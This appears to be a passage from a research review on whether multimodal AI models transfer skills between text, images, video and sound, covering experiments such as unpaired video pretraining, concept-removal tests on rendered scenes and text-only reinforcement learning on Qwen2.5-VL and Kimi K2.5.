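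Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on one modality can't immediately process raw data from another. They compare this to a question William Molyneux posed in 1688, whether a person born blind who gained sight could tell shapes apart by vision alone. They cite evidence that children in this position can't do so at once but learn quickly. The expected benefit is therefore a learning advantage, not zero-shot transfer. GeoWarP finds a conversion between two sets of embeddings without pairs, but it is a separate program with access to both sets. It doesn't show whether one network would find such a conversion by itself while training on unpaired text and images.

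A learned conversion may also fail on things missing from its training data. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model with about 7 billion weights. They gave it an encoder, trained only to classify images, that could recognise pizzas, umbrellas and toothbrushes, and the language model had already learned the words for them. They then removed these and other chosen concepts from the paired data used to train the two parts to work together. The resulting model named the missing concepts in 21.5 per cent of test images, against 87.3 per cent for a model trained on all the data. In a much smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2 and 84.0 per cent.

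The scoring was strict, since an answer counted only if it contained the right word. One answer described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which suggests the model recognised the pizza but didn't name it. Training on answers that never contained "pizza" may also have made the model less likely to use the word. But another answer described an umbrella as a colourful kite, and wording alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. If the two arrangements had matched closely, the conversion learned from other objects should have worked for these too.

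Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the same mismatch causes other failures, such as miscounting the legs of a three-legged chicken. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose encoder had a higher mutual nearest-neighbour score with the language model tended to do better on four tests of common visual failures, but the score had almost no relationship to performance on two tests of visual reasoning. The encoders also differed in how they had been trained, so better alignment may not be what improved the results. The researchers have not yet shown that improving alignment reduces the failures.

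## Training on text and images together, with and without paired examples

The LessWrong commenter claimed that a single model trained on text and on separate videos couldn't talk sensibly about the videos. Starting from an existing language model makes this hard to test, because nobody can separate the effects of the new training from those of the earlier training. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues therefore trained models from random weights on several mixtures of text, video and captioned images.

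### One network with two kinds of error

The standard network is a transformer with 2.3 billion weights. Text tokens and image patches pass through the same attention layers but separate feedforward layers, so each token uses about 1.5 billion weights. A frozen encoder, SigLIP 2, turns each picture into 256 lists of numbers. Video is handled as a series of pictures, one per second.

For text, the error $\mathcal L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual one for next-token prediction. Image patches have no fixed vocabulary to choose from, so for them the model learns to turn noise into a picture, a method called *flow matching*. The program takes the encoder's lists for a real picture, $z_0$, draws random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two in a random proportion $t$ between 0 and 1:

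$$z_t=(1-t)\,\varepsilon+t\,z_0,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{flow}}=\mathbb E\,\lVert v(z_t,t)-(z_0-\varepsilon)\rVert^2$$

The network receives the mixture $z_t$ and anything earlier in the sequence, and predicts $v$, the change that leads from the noise to the picture. Suppose one number in the picture is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and $t$ is 0.25. The network receives −0.1 and should predict 1.2. If it predicts 1.0, the squared error is 0.04. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and takes 25 steps in the predicted direction, and a separate decoder converts the result into pixels.

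Training lowers a weighted sum of the two errors:

$$\mathcal L=1.0\,\mathcal L_{\text{text}}+3.0\,\mathcal L_{\text{flow}}$$

A model can lower this sum without connecting words to pictures. If a sequence contains a photograph followed by its caption, using the photograph helps the model predict a word like "squirrel". But if the data consists only of pages of text and uncaptioned videos, no example contains both words and pictures, so looking at a picture never helps the model choose a word. Any connection between the two would have to be a by-product of using the same weights for both.

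### Text and uncaptioned video

Tong and colleagues trained three multimodal models on about a trillion tokens each, half text and half visual data. The visual data was raw video for the first model, captioned images for the second, and a mixture of video, captioned images and videos labelled with actions for the third. They trained a fourth model only on the same 520 billion tokens of text.

Adding video did little or no harm to language performance. The researchers measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average text error. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. On ordinary web text, the model trained with video had a slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model. Of the three mixtures, the one with captioned images led to the highest perplexity. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this, rather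 than the pictures, because captions differ from normal writing. On a second, less familiar collection of text, the models trained on all three mixtures did slightly worse than the text-only model.

Captioned images helped models answer questions about pictures, and the full mixture did best. Tong and colleagues call image-text pairs essential for both understanding and generating images. This is a stronger claim than the experiment supports, because every model was fine-tuned before the test on Cambrian-7M, a collection of about seven million instructions with answers, many of them about images. Even the model trained on text and raw video had therefore seen plenty of paired data before it was tested. The comparison shows that pairs during pretraining improve the answers a model gives after fine-tuning. It doesn't show what the video model could have answered before fine-tuning, which is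 what the commenter's claim is about. The researchers also left that model out of the image-generation tests because it had never trained on captions.

The video was not entirely free of language either, because its encoder, SigLIP 2, learned from images with text, as CLIP did. A strict test would use raw pixels or an encoder trained without text, such as DINOv2. Tong and colleagues trained versions with each, and the raw-pixel version was not far behind on questions about pictures, but its training included captioned images.

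A smaller experiment gives better evidence that unlabelled video is useful. One model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images, and another on 100 billion. Three more trained on 20 billion tokens of these questions plus 80 billion tokens of either unlabelled video, captioned images or plain text. All three beat both of the models that trained only on questions.

The win over the 100-billion-token model may be less impressive than it sounds. If the questions came from Cambrian-7M, 100 billion tokens would be about 14,000 per example, and a picture takes up only 256. The model would have repeated each example many times, with less to learn each time. Text and captioned images also helped, so some of the gain from video may come from more varied training. Still, video with no words attached gave a model a learning advantage, making it better at answering questions in words once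 it had some questions to learn from.

Video also helped with a robotics task in which the model sees four frames from a moving camera and a movement written as numbers, then predicts the next view. Training on 50 billion tokens of this task and 50 billion of raw video worked better than training on 100 billion tokens of the task alone, and video helped more than text or captioned images did. With 200 billion tokens of training, raising the task's share above 1 per cent made almost no difference.

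The model could follow typed commands such as "get out of the shadow!", which the researchers describe as a zero-shot ability. However, their action data included about 12 million video clips with written descriptions of the movement, so the model had probably trained on words paired with motion, even if not on that command.

### Better image models from unrelated text

Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, asked more narrowly whether text can make a model better at images when no sentence is paired with a particular picture. Their method runs pictures and text through separate encoders, then passes them in turn through one shared network. It doesn't try to guess which sentence goes with which picture.

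They begin with a simplified mathematical case. Some facts about the world, $\theta_c$, affect both modalities, while others affect only pictures ($\theta_x$) or only text ($\theta_y$):

$$X_i=A_{c,i}\theta_c+A_{x,i}\theta_x+\text{noise},\qquad Y_j=B_{c,j}\theta_c+B_{y,j}\theta_y+\text{noise}$$

Each picture $X_i$ and each text $Y_j$ gives information about $\theta_c$, and because the samples are independent, the information adds up. If one shared fact is the only thing to estimate and the pictures supply 4 units of information, the variance of the best estimate is 1/4. Text that supplies one more unit lowers the variance to 1/5, even if no text is matched to a picture. Text can help more than additional pictures if it covers something that pictures miss.

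But the proof assumes that the matrices $A$ and $B$ are known, so the learner already knows how each shared fact appears in pictures and in text. Similarly, two surveys of a mountain, one in metres and one in feet, are easy to combine if you know the units. A model that trains on unpaired data has to learn how pictures and text correspond, which is the hard part of the commenter's example. The theory explains why unpaired text contains useful information about pictures, but not how a network would find it.

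Gupta and colleagues report gains on ten standard image benchmarks and with several encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. Adding sound as a third modality improved results further. They also found single units in the network that respond to related pictures and text.

"Unpaired" covers two situations. In one, the network only learns to predict the next patch or token in each modality, so nothing connects the two modalities. In the other, both pictures and texts have category labels, and the same classifier learns from both. No picture has its own sentence, but a shared label such as "dog" connects a photograph to a text, and such labels could explain units that respond to both. The commenter's videos have no labels. The improvement in these experiments is mostly in classifying pictures or sounds, which a model can do without being able to describe them.

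### Text gives more than it gets

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from the same group as *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained models on text and images together. It kept the image data fixed at 50 billion tokens and added between zero and 200 billion tokens of text. More text improved scores on all four groups of picture tests from the earlier study, again after fine-tuning on Cambrian-7M. It also lowered the error in predicting pictures, even those without captions.

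A further test suggests that the meaning of the text had little to do with that last result, even though it looks like transfer from text to images without any pairs. The researchers paired the same photographs with three kinds of writing: real web pages, random strings of letters, and "words" made of one letter repeated a few times. The repeated letters helped most. Simple data also helped in the other direction. Training on plain single-colour pictures lowered text perplexity by 0.211, though such pictures can't teach a model English, while real photographs raised it by 0.075 and video by 0.052. As with the brackets that Shinnick and colleagues used, an easy task can improve training without supplying any knowledge. The researchers think that joint training has a general benefit, which harder data cancels out by competing for the network's capacity.

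They also used the easy data to find out which parts of the network should be shared. Negative numbers in the table mean a lower error than training on one modality alone:

| Parts kept separate for text and images | Text perplexity | Image error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Feedforward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Feedforward and attention layers | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| All three parts tested | about 0 | about 0 |

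Sharing every part of the network worsened results on both text and images, while sharing only attention and the final normalisation, which rescales signals, helped most. Tong and colleagues found a similar mix of separate and shared parts in a network that learned its own arrangement. Each layer had 256 small feedforward networks, or *experts*, and the model learned to pick 16 for each token. Most experts handled mainly text. Image experts and experts that handled both were more common in the later layers. This model had also trained on captioned images, so combining text and images could help it in training.

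Training on images did little to improve performance on language. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding training on captions slightly lowered language scores, and adding training on drawing made no clear difference to language or to answering questions about pictures. A possible exception comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* trained models of six sizes, with no pretrained encoder, on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents. The largest model, which uses 3 billion weights for each token, scored 41.4 per cent on questions about mazes and maps described entirely in words when trained with the full amount of image data, and 36.0 per cent when trained without any.

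These scores moved around a good deal during training, and the text-only model had reached 40.3 per cent one checkpoint earlier. Averaging the last four checkpoints of each run gives a steadier comparison:

| Image data (billion tokens) | Final score | Average of last four checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0% | 38.1% |
| 25 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 36.6% |
| 75 | 41.4% | 42.1% |

The model trained on the most image data is still four points ahead of the text-only model, but the one trained on 50 billion tokens is behind the text-only model. If training on images gave models a general sense of space, 50 billion tokens should have helped at least as much as 25 billion. But Wu and colleagues found that the advantage of the full amount of image data grew with model size, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The gain across all 16 text tests was smaller, from 44.8 to 46.0 per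 cent.

Wu and colleagues estimate that a model trained on 30 image tokens for every 100 text tokens needs 16.9 per cent more computation in total to predict text as well as a text-only model. It needs about 10 per cent less computation on the text itself, so the images do help somewhat, but a developer who cared only about text would still do better to train on text alone.

### Drawing yellow and naming it

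Real photographs and captions contain too many concepts for anyone to trace where a model learned a particular one. For a controlled test, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses about a million simple rendered scenes, each with one to seven coloured objects. A model trained on these scenes learned to draw them from descriptions, and to describe them and answer questions about them.

They then removed one concept from one kind of training. To remove yellow from drawing, for example, they dropped every scene with a yellow object from the drawing data but left yellow in the descriptions and questions. They then tested whether the model could draw a yellow triangle, and another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, judged the drawings. In the reverse experiment, they kept yellow objects in the drawing data but removed yellow from the descriptions and questions, then asked the model to name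 the colour of a yellow triangle.

Each result should be compared with two other models, one trained on the concept in both ways and one never trained on it. The second comparison matters most for concepts with familiar parts, because a model that has never drawn anything at the "front-left" may still do so by combining "front-right" and "behind-left". A result counts as transfer only if the score is higher than that of the model with no exposure.

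| Concept removed | From questions to drawing | From drawing to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | None | None |
| Shape | None | None |
| Spatial relation | Partial | None |
| Size | Partial | None |
| Number of objects | Partial | Slight |

Each concept had 100 drawings or questions, so a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the slight transfer for counting could be luck. The failure for colour and shape is more striking, because a model that could draw a yellow triangle on request still couldn't name its colour. Both kinds of training paired pictures with words, which is far more help than the commenter's model would get.

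Drawing had still taught the model something about yellow. The researchers continued training with the missing colour or shape put back, and tested the models every 200 steps for 2,000 steps. Models that had already drawn the colour or shape learned to name it much faster, and their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than for models with no exposure to it. Having named a colour did not help models learn to draw it, and having named a shape helped only a little.

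The researchers think that drawing requires fine detail, which a model can later attach to words, whereas naming needs only a coarse impression. Part of the zero-shot failure may have a simpler explanation. Thousands of training questions had other colours as answers and none had "yellow", so the model may have learned never to give that answer, much as LLaVA may have learned not to write "pizza". If so, the later training would have made the model able to answer "yellow" as well as connecting that answer to the picture.

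### When to add the pictures

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* argues against finishing training on text before starting on pictures, even if text helps with pictures more than pictures help with text. After long training on text alone, a model that starts learning from pictures tends to rely on what it can guess from the words and make less use of the picture, which the paper calls *vision laziness*.

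The researchers took models that had trained on between zero and 800 billion tokens of text and trained each on another 200 billion tokens, half of them visual. The feedforward layers for images always started from random weights. The longer a model had trained on text, the weaker the signals from those layers became, and the less the words in its captions attended to the image patches.

A stronger language model may need less from the picture to write the same caption, so weak signals are not necessarily a fault. The fall in attention is more direct evidence, though it may not be why the answers got worse. Vision laziness would fit the findings of Ma and colleagues, whose models gave the correct answer to a sum instead of the wrong answer a boy had written. But nobody has tested whether earlier training on images would prevent this mistake.

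The comparison of final scores is less clear. In one series with a fixed budget of a trillion tokens, almost every visual score fell as the researchers added pictures later. But the models that started later also saw fewer pictures, in the most extreme case 100 billion tokens' worth instead of 500 billion. A larger test avoided this problem by giving two models with 13.5 billion weights the same number of image tokens. One trained on pictures throughout, and the other only in the last 40 per cent of training. The first averaged 41.4 per cent on the 16 picture tests and the second 40.7. On language, they scored 52.9 and 51.8 per cent. The second model did slightly better at reading text and charts. With only one run of each, so small a difference on pictures is weak evidence that early training is necessary.

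In *Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) trained 300 models and found instead that adding images 80 per cent of the way through text training worked best, about 2 per cent better than waiting until the end. They took a language model with 1.4 billion weights at several points in its training on 4.3 trillion tokens of text. From each point, they trained it on 28 billion more tokens, a tenth of them from captioned images, and then fine-tuned it on picture questions. Adding images to a model with random weights made both picture and text scores worse.

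Neither study tests the alternative entirely fairly. The models that Keh and colleagues trained on images from the start saw only 28 billion tokens, while those that started on images at 80 per cent had already seen 3.4 trillion tokens of text. Keh and colleagues expect longer training to help the models that saw images from the start. Waiting until the end was also a disadvantage, because the learning rate had fallen so low that it had to be raised again, which can disturb what a model has learned. Both studies are compatible with adding images before text training ends, and some recent models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, mix them in early. The best starting point probably depends on how much image data there is.

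Tong and colleagues estimated how much a model needs. For a given amount of computation $C$, they found the model size $N$ and number of training tokens $D$ that gave the lowest error, then fitted

$$N\propto C^{a},\qquad D\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1$$

For text, $b$ was 0.53, so extra computation should be split about equally between a larger model and more data. For images it was 0.63, so more of it should go into data. If both trends continued, making a model 100 times larger would increase the ratio of image data to text data needed by a factor of 14. Wu and colleagues found a much lower $b$ for their image data, between 0.31 and 0.38, but their models predict only the text that accompanies images. The greater need for data may therefore come from generating images rather than from answering questions.

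The data a model needs to learn drawing may not have to come from drawing practice, either. In another test, using a model with 13.5 billion weights, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* cut drawing from 25 to 5 per cent of the training data and replaced it with text. Average accuracy on pictures rose from 41.4 to 43.1 per cent, and the drawings matched their descriptions slightly better than before, although the error in predicting pictures rose a little.

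### What remains of the claim about videos

The commenter was probably right that such a model couldn't usefully discuss its videos. None of these experiments produced a model that could describe pictures after training only on unpaired text and images, and the way training works gives little reason to expect one. The model that could draw yellow but not name it suggests that even some paired data isn't enough if it doesn't train the model to give the right kind of answer.

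The words "at all" are harder to defend. Nobody asked the model trained on text and raw video any questions before fine-tuning it, and GeoWarP shows that the data contain enough common structure for a rough match. A network might find some of that structure by itself, though correctly guessing the type of scene a few times would be much less than holding a conversation about a video.

The commenter was wrong to treat the absence of that conversation as a sign that the two kinds of training had stayed separate. Unlabelled video improved later answers about images, and drawing a colour made its name quicker to learn. These results also weaken the argument from Gemini, because if unpaired data mainly speeds up learning from pairs, the benefit would be hard to notice in a product whose developers already have plenty of pairs.

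It could matter much more for the seismograph, because there are few written descriptions of its readings. Training on years of unlabelled readings wouldn't be enough for the model to answer questions about them, but it might reduce the number that a seismologist has to describe before the model can.

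## Training on text alone after a model can already see or hear

The models in the previous section were still learning how pictures and words go together. Other experiments take a model that has already learned this and train it further on text alone. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, for example, can already describe a photograph and read a chart. If researchers train it on written maths problems and it gets better at problems with diagrams, a skill learned from text has carried over to images through a connection the model already had. Gu and colleagues aimed for this kind of transfer with captions. It appeals to developers because written problems with checkable answers are much easier to collect than good questions about pictures.

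### Written maths and questions about pictures

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-REASONER*, trained the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL in two steps, neither of which used an image. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 114,000 maths, coding and science questions, with long worked answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The second was reinforcement learning on 57,000 written maths problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward $r$ of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The method, which most of the studies in this section use, then compares each answer with the others in its group:

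$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, each gets a value of zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The table compares the model, before and after this training, with the best of four similar-sized models trained on reasoning problems with images. MMMU and MMMU-Pro cover many university subjects, and the other two tests are mainly maths.

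| Accuracy | Before | After text-only training | Best model trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 53.0% | 56.4% | 55.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | 38.7% | 43.0% | 40.7% |
| MathVista | 62.8% | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| MathVision | 25.0% | 29.6% | 29.9% |

The last column shows that a good text-only method could compete with the image-based methods of early 2025. It doesn't show that text is better training material than images, because the other models used different data and methods.

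Some of the improvement came on questions that can be answered without the picture. Liu and colleagues hid the images, had the model answer each question three times both before and after training, and removed the questions that could be solved consistently from the words alone. On MathVista, this removed 257 of 1,000 questions and cut the gain from 6.2 to 2.7 points. On the other three tests, the gain shrank by about a third, to between 2.1 and 3.2 points. The remaining gain is on questions where the picture matters, which is good evidence of zero-shot transfer.

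### Image operations written as code

In *Kimi K2.5*, Kimi Team (2026) applied text-only fine-tuning to a far larger model, with about a trillion weights, trained on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. The team wanted the model to use tools on images, for example to crop or measure something. They fine-tuned it on text in which programs carried out the image operations, instead of collecting worked examples with pictures. A program can estimate the size of an object, for instance, by turning the picture into pure black and white and counting pixels. The team calls this method *zero-vision SFT* (supervised fine-tuning).

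In preliminary experiments, fine-tuning on text and images together gave much worse results on visual tasks that involve tools than fine-tuning on text alone. The team suggests that its image examples may not have been good enough, which would make the comparison unfair.

Text-only fine-tuning also left the model with a serious fault, because it sometimes ignored images it needed to look at. The team corrected this with reinforcement learning on tasks that require the picture, such as counting objects and reading charts. Scores on four image tests kept rising during this stage. This rise shows that text-only fine-tuning was a good enough starting point, but not how much visual skill it added by itself.

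Kimi Team thinks the method worked because the model had learned from text and images together throughout pretraining. The team also compared three times for adding images:

| Images added | Share of images from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
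| Halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

All three models saw the same amount of image data, since 10 per cent of the whole run equals 20 per cent of half of it or 50 per cent of a fifth, so the comparison is a fairer test of timing than some of those in the previous section. Starting early gave the best result in every column but one. The team's explanation requires early mixing to make later text-only fine-tuning more effective, but the scores don't show whether it does.

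Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mage-VL*, tried a similar method with far less data. One version of their model had the usual fine-tuning on instructions about images. The other skipped this and instead had written maths and code mixed into its earlier training on images and text. Both then had reinforcement learning with images. The version with written maths and code averaged 54.3 per cent on 24 image tests, against 49.0 for the other, and reached its best result in half as many steps. It was 7.9 points ahead on reasoning but only 0.6 ahead on general questions about pictures, and 7 points behind on RealWorldQA, a test of real-world perception. Text can evidently help with visual reasoning without trillions of tokens of joint pretraining.

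### Sound and video

The same approach raises scores on questions about sound, but this improvement may have little to do with listening. In *Omni-R1*, Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Omni, a relative of Qwen2.5-VL that also accepts sound. They trained it by reinforcement learning on written four-choice science questions. Its accuracy on a test of speech, music and other sounds rose from 65.9 to 68.2 per cent, close to the 68.6 per cent it reached when trained on recordings.

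They then repeated the test without the recordings:

| | With sound | Without sound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, before | 65.9% | 49.3% | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, after text training | 68.2% | 51.7% | 16.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio, before | 52.7% | 30.5% | 22.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio, after text training | 60.2% | 42.2% | 18.0 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent. Text training improved the newer model by the same amount with or without audio, and it improved the older model more without audio. Both models got better at working out a plausible answer from the question and the options. Rouditchenko and colleagues concluded that even training with recordings had mostly improved reasoning about text.

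Text training has more room to help with questions that combine sight and sound over time. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning*, asked nine models about single facts in videos, and 94.7 per cent of the answers were correct. They then wrote questions that combined two or three of the facts that all nine models had got right. Average accuracy fell to 64.1 per cent for two facts and 62.3 per cent for three. For example, a model might correctly identify what a speaker said and what was on the table, but fail to answer a question that combines them.

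Cheng and colleagues tried to improve this skill in Qwen2.5-Omni with written scripts that describe what happens in a video and what people say. The table gives averages over nine reasoning scores and five perception scores, with the training cost in hours of use of a single processor:

| | Reasoning | Perception | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 39.80 | 77.37 | – |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with video and sound | 47.37 | 79.07 | 655 |
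| Fine-tuning on text | 39.92 | 73.35 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on text | 49.39 | 76.41 | 284 |
| The same, then a short stage with video and sound | 48.48 | 78.50 | 367 |

Text-only training improved all nine reasoning scores and beat training on real video and sound at less than half the cost. Perception scores all fell slightly, but a short final stage of training with video and sound raised them above their original level. In a separate experiment on tasks that require tools, text-only training raised the success rate from 3.6 to 13.1 per cent, about the same as the 13.3 per cent from training with images and sound.

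Two of the nine tests account for half of the gain in reasoning. In one of them, the model has to give a suitable remark for a social situation, and another language model grades its replies. Without that test, the lead over training with video and sound falls from 2.0 points to 1.0. The average score of Qwen3-Omni, a larger model that had only the fine-tuning stage, rose by 2.6 points, but it would have fallen by 0.5 without that test.

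The text was also closely related to video, because the scripts came from descriptions of real videos and the two kinds of reinforcement learning used the same questions. The text-trained model was therefore practising questions about videos, with a description in place of each video. To test whether real videos were necessary, the researchers had a language model invent the scripts, questions and worked answers without any recordings. Training on these produced four-fifths of the original gain, raising the reasoning score to 47.50, about the same as training with video and sound.

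So the benefit doesn't depend on information from real videos. But the invented scripts still imitate videos, with timed descriptions of sights, speech and sounds, and the questions require a model to combine them. After the same fine-tuning on general reasoning, reinforcement learning on general and maths questions gave a score of 44.64, compared with 48.91 for the video scripts. Practising any kind of reasoning seems to help, and practising the type of question in the tests seems to help considerably more.

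### Near-perfect in words, close to guessing in pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*, report a failure on a puzzle much like the grid in the first section. In one task of their test, ComPABench, a model must give the position of the shape nearest to a target on a grid, which ranges from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10 and contains two to six shapes. In another, it must give the total area of several shapes. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 written examples of each task, then tested both models on 500 written and 500 drawn versions.

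After fine-tuning on text, the 3-billion-weight model solved 99.2 per cent of the written grids and 4.8 per cent of the drawn ones. The 7-billion-weight model solved 99.8 and 4.2 per cent. With reinforcement learning on text, the two models solved 6.2 and 5.2 per cent of the drawn grids, respectively.

The models were about as bad at drawn grids before the text training as after it, so the training doesn't seem to have damaged their vision. Li and colleagues describe the scores after reinforcement learning as barely higher than those of the original models, which must therefore have scored roughly 5 per cent too. Choosing a cell at random would be right about 4 per cent of the time if all grid sizes were equally common, so both scores were close to chance. The models had also done well on the written versions from the start, so they had little left to learn from the training. The experiment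 mostly shows that a gap between text and images already existed, and that more practice in text did not close it.

Training on text first did help when the next stage was reinforcement learning with images. The smaller model reached 64.4 per cent on the drawn grids with text training first, compared with 49.6 per cent without it. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so a model has to find a method that works before it can improve. A model that has already practised the method in words should get more answers right once it starts to read the grid, which gives it more successes to learn from. Text training didn't help when the next stage was fine-tuning with images, which supplies the method in worked examples. The larger model scored 89.6 per cent with text training first and 91.8 per cent without it.

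The test of this advantage is less strict than the one in the first section. The model that started with text had more training in total, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained for the same time on unrelated text.

### Why the results differ

The amount of earlier training on images can't explain why X-Reasoner succeeded and the grid models failed, because both studies used the same 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-VL. A model no doubt needs some connection between text and images before text training can help with pictures, but Qwen2.5-VL already had one in both studies.

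Reinforcement learning often works better than fine-tuning. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning on text raised the reasoning score by only 0.1 points, and reinforcement learning then added 9.5. Fine-tuning also worsened perception, and reinforcement learning, again on text alone, reversed most of that loss. But Liu and colleagues found little difference between the methods. On MMMU-Pro, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.3 to 40.4 per cent, reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6, and the two together raised it to 42.5. Models trained on text with reinforcement learning also failed to solve the drawn grids, so the choice of method can't be the main reason for that failure.

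Narrow training data is part of the explanation. The grid models trained on 8,000 examples of two puzzles, and what they learned in fine-tuning didn't carry over to other written questions. Li and colleagues asked them for the combined area of the target and its nearest neighbour, which requires both of the practised skills. The 7-billion-weight model solved 46.4 per cent of these written problems before training and 2.2 per cent after fine-tuning on the separate skills. Reinforcement learning on the same data raised its score to 81.2 per cent. *Vero* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on one kind of visual task often failed to improve performance on other kinds or made it worse, while training on a mixture of six kinds avoided the harm.

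Variety matters less when the training teaches a generally useful way to reason. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on medical questions alone, and its accuracy on maths problems with pictures still rose from 24.7 to 26.2 per cent. Training on written maths raised it to 28.1 per cent. But it isn't clear that text, however varied, would teach a model to find a shape in a drawn grid.

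The distinction between perception and reasoning fits the results best. The video models could already recognise single facts but needed practice combining them, which text can provide. The grid models could already reason about nearest shapes, but their scores suggest they couldn't read the positions from a drawing. Asking them to list the position of each shape would directly test this explanation.

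Perception may also limit how much text training can improve results on ordinary tests. *From Seeing to Thinking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to examine wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, a later model in the same family, on three sets of visual maths problems. Claude attributed 86.9 per cent of the errors to misreading the picture, and people agreed in 33 of the 40 cases they checked. In one example, a model attached a length to the wrong part of a triangle and repeated the mistake each time it looked again. Learning to reason better from text can do little to fix such errors, which may be why X-Reasoner gained only a few points.

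Wu and colleagues also tested the order of training on Qwen2.5-VL. Average accuracy on visual maths was 42.3 per cent when they trained perception first, then written reasoning, then visual reasoning. Swapping the first two stages gave 42.9 per cent, but reversing the original order gave only 37.7 per cent. The same reversal lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by only about a point. Practising the separate skills before combining them seems sensible, though how much it helps depends on the model.

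Cheng and colleagues looked for a separation between the two skills in the weights of a smaller Qwen2.5-Omni. They calculated $g_R$, the direction of change that most quickly reduces error on the combined questions, and $g_E$, the same for single facts. Then they removed from $g_R$ the part that also affects single facts:

$$r=g_R-\frac{g_E^{\top}g_R}{\lVert g_E\rVert^2}\,g_E$$

A small step along the original direction reduced the reasoning error by 7.36 per cent and the perception error by 2.08 per cent. A step of the same length along $r$ reduced them by 6.01 and 0.06 per cent. Most of the improvement in reasoning was therefore possible with almost no improvement in perception. The calculation covers only one step from the starting weights, so the two skills may affect each other more over a full training run.

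Some of what a model learns from text can be copied into another model. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, calculated how reinforcement learning had changed a language model's weights, then added the main directions of change to a vision-language model. In 12 of 15 comparisons, the vision-language model did better on visual reasoning than when they added the whole change. The rest of the change may have been too specific to the original model to be useful in another.

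On the second ComPABench task, the larger model solved only 28.0 per cent of problems with images after reinforcement learning on text, compared with 74.6 per cent after reinforcement learning with images. This result is harder to explain by poor perception alone, because the pictures give each shape's dimensions as printed numbers, which should be easier to read than positions in an unlabelled grid. The model may have been able to read many of the numbers but not to apply the method it used on text problems to them.

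*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) offers a possible reason. The researchers gave vision-language models the same tasks in text and in images, such as counting the bananas in a written list or in a picture, and identified the parts of the network that each version relied on. On average, the two versions shared only 18 per cent of these parts. If text training mainly strengthens the parts used for text, much of the benefit may not carry over to images.

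The style of the image can also matter. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested models on written questions shown as pictures of text. On arithmetic word problems, several models lost more than 60 points, although the words were the same. But with pages from real documents, almost all the models did better on one of two tests when they saw the page as an image instead of plain text. ComPABench uses computer-drawn shapes and grids, so part of the failure on it could come from an unfamiliar kind of picture.

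### From pictures back to text

Skills might also carry over from images to text. After reinforcement learning on images, Kimi K2.5's scores on three text-only tests rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond and from 56.7 to 58.9 on LongBench v2. Kimi Team suggests that the model became less uncertain on written questions that resemble visual tasks, such as counting. But these are only scores before and after one stage of training, and the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text might have produced a similar gain.

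The benefit of training with images can survive later training on text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares two models, one fine-tuned on worked reasoning with images and the other without, after both had text-only reinforcement learning. The model trained with images kept its lead in reasoning and increased its lead in maths, though there was only one run of each.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a geometry task that is trivial with a picture but requires visualisation when the lines are given only as written coordinates. Vision-language models based on Qwen2.5 and Mistral did well with the picture. On the written version, where image training might most have been expected to help, they did no better than similar language models without it.

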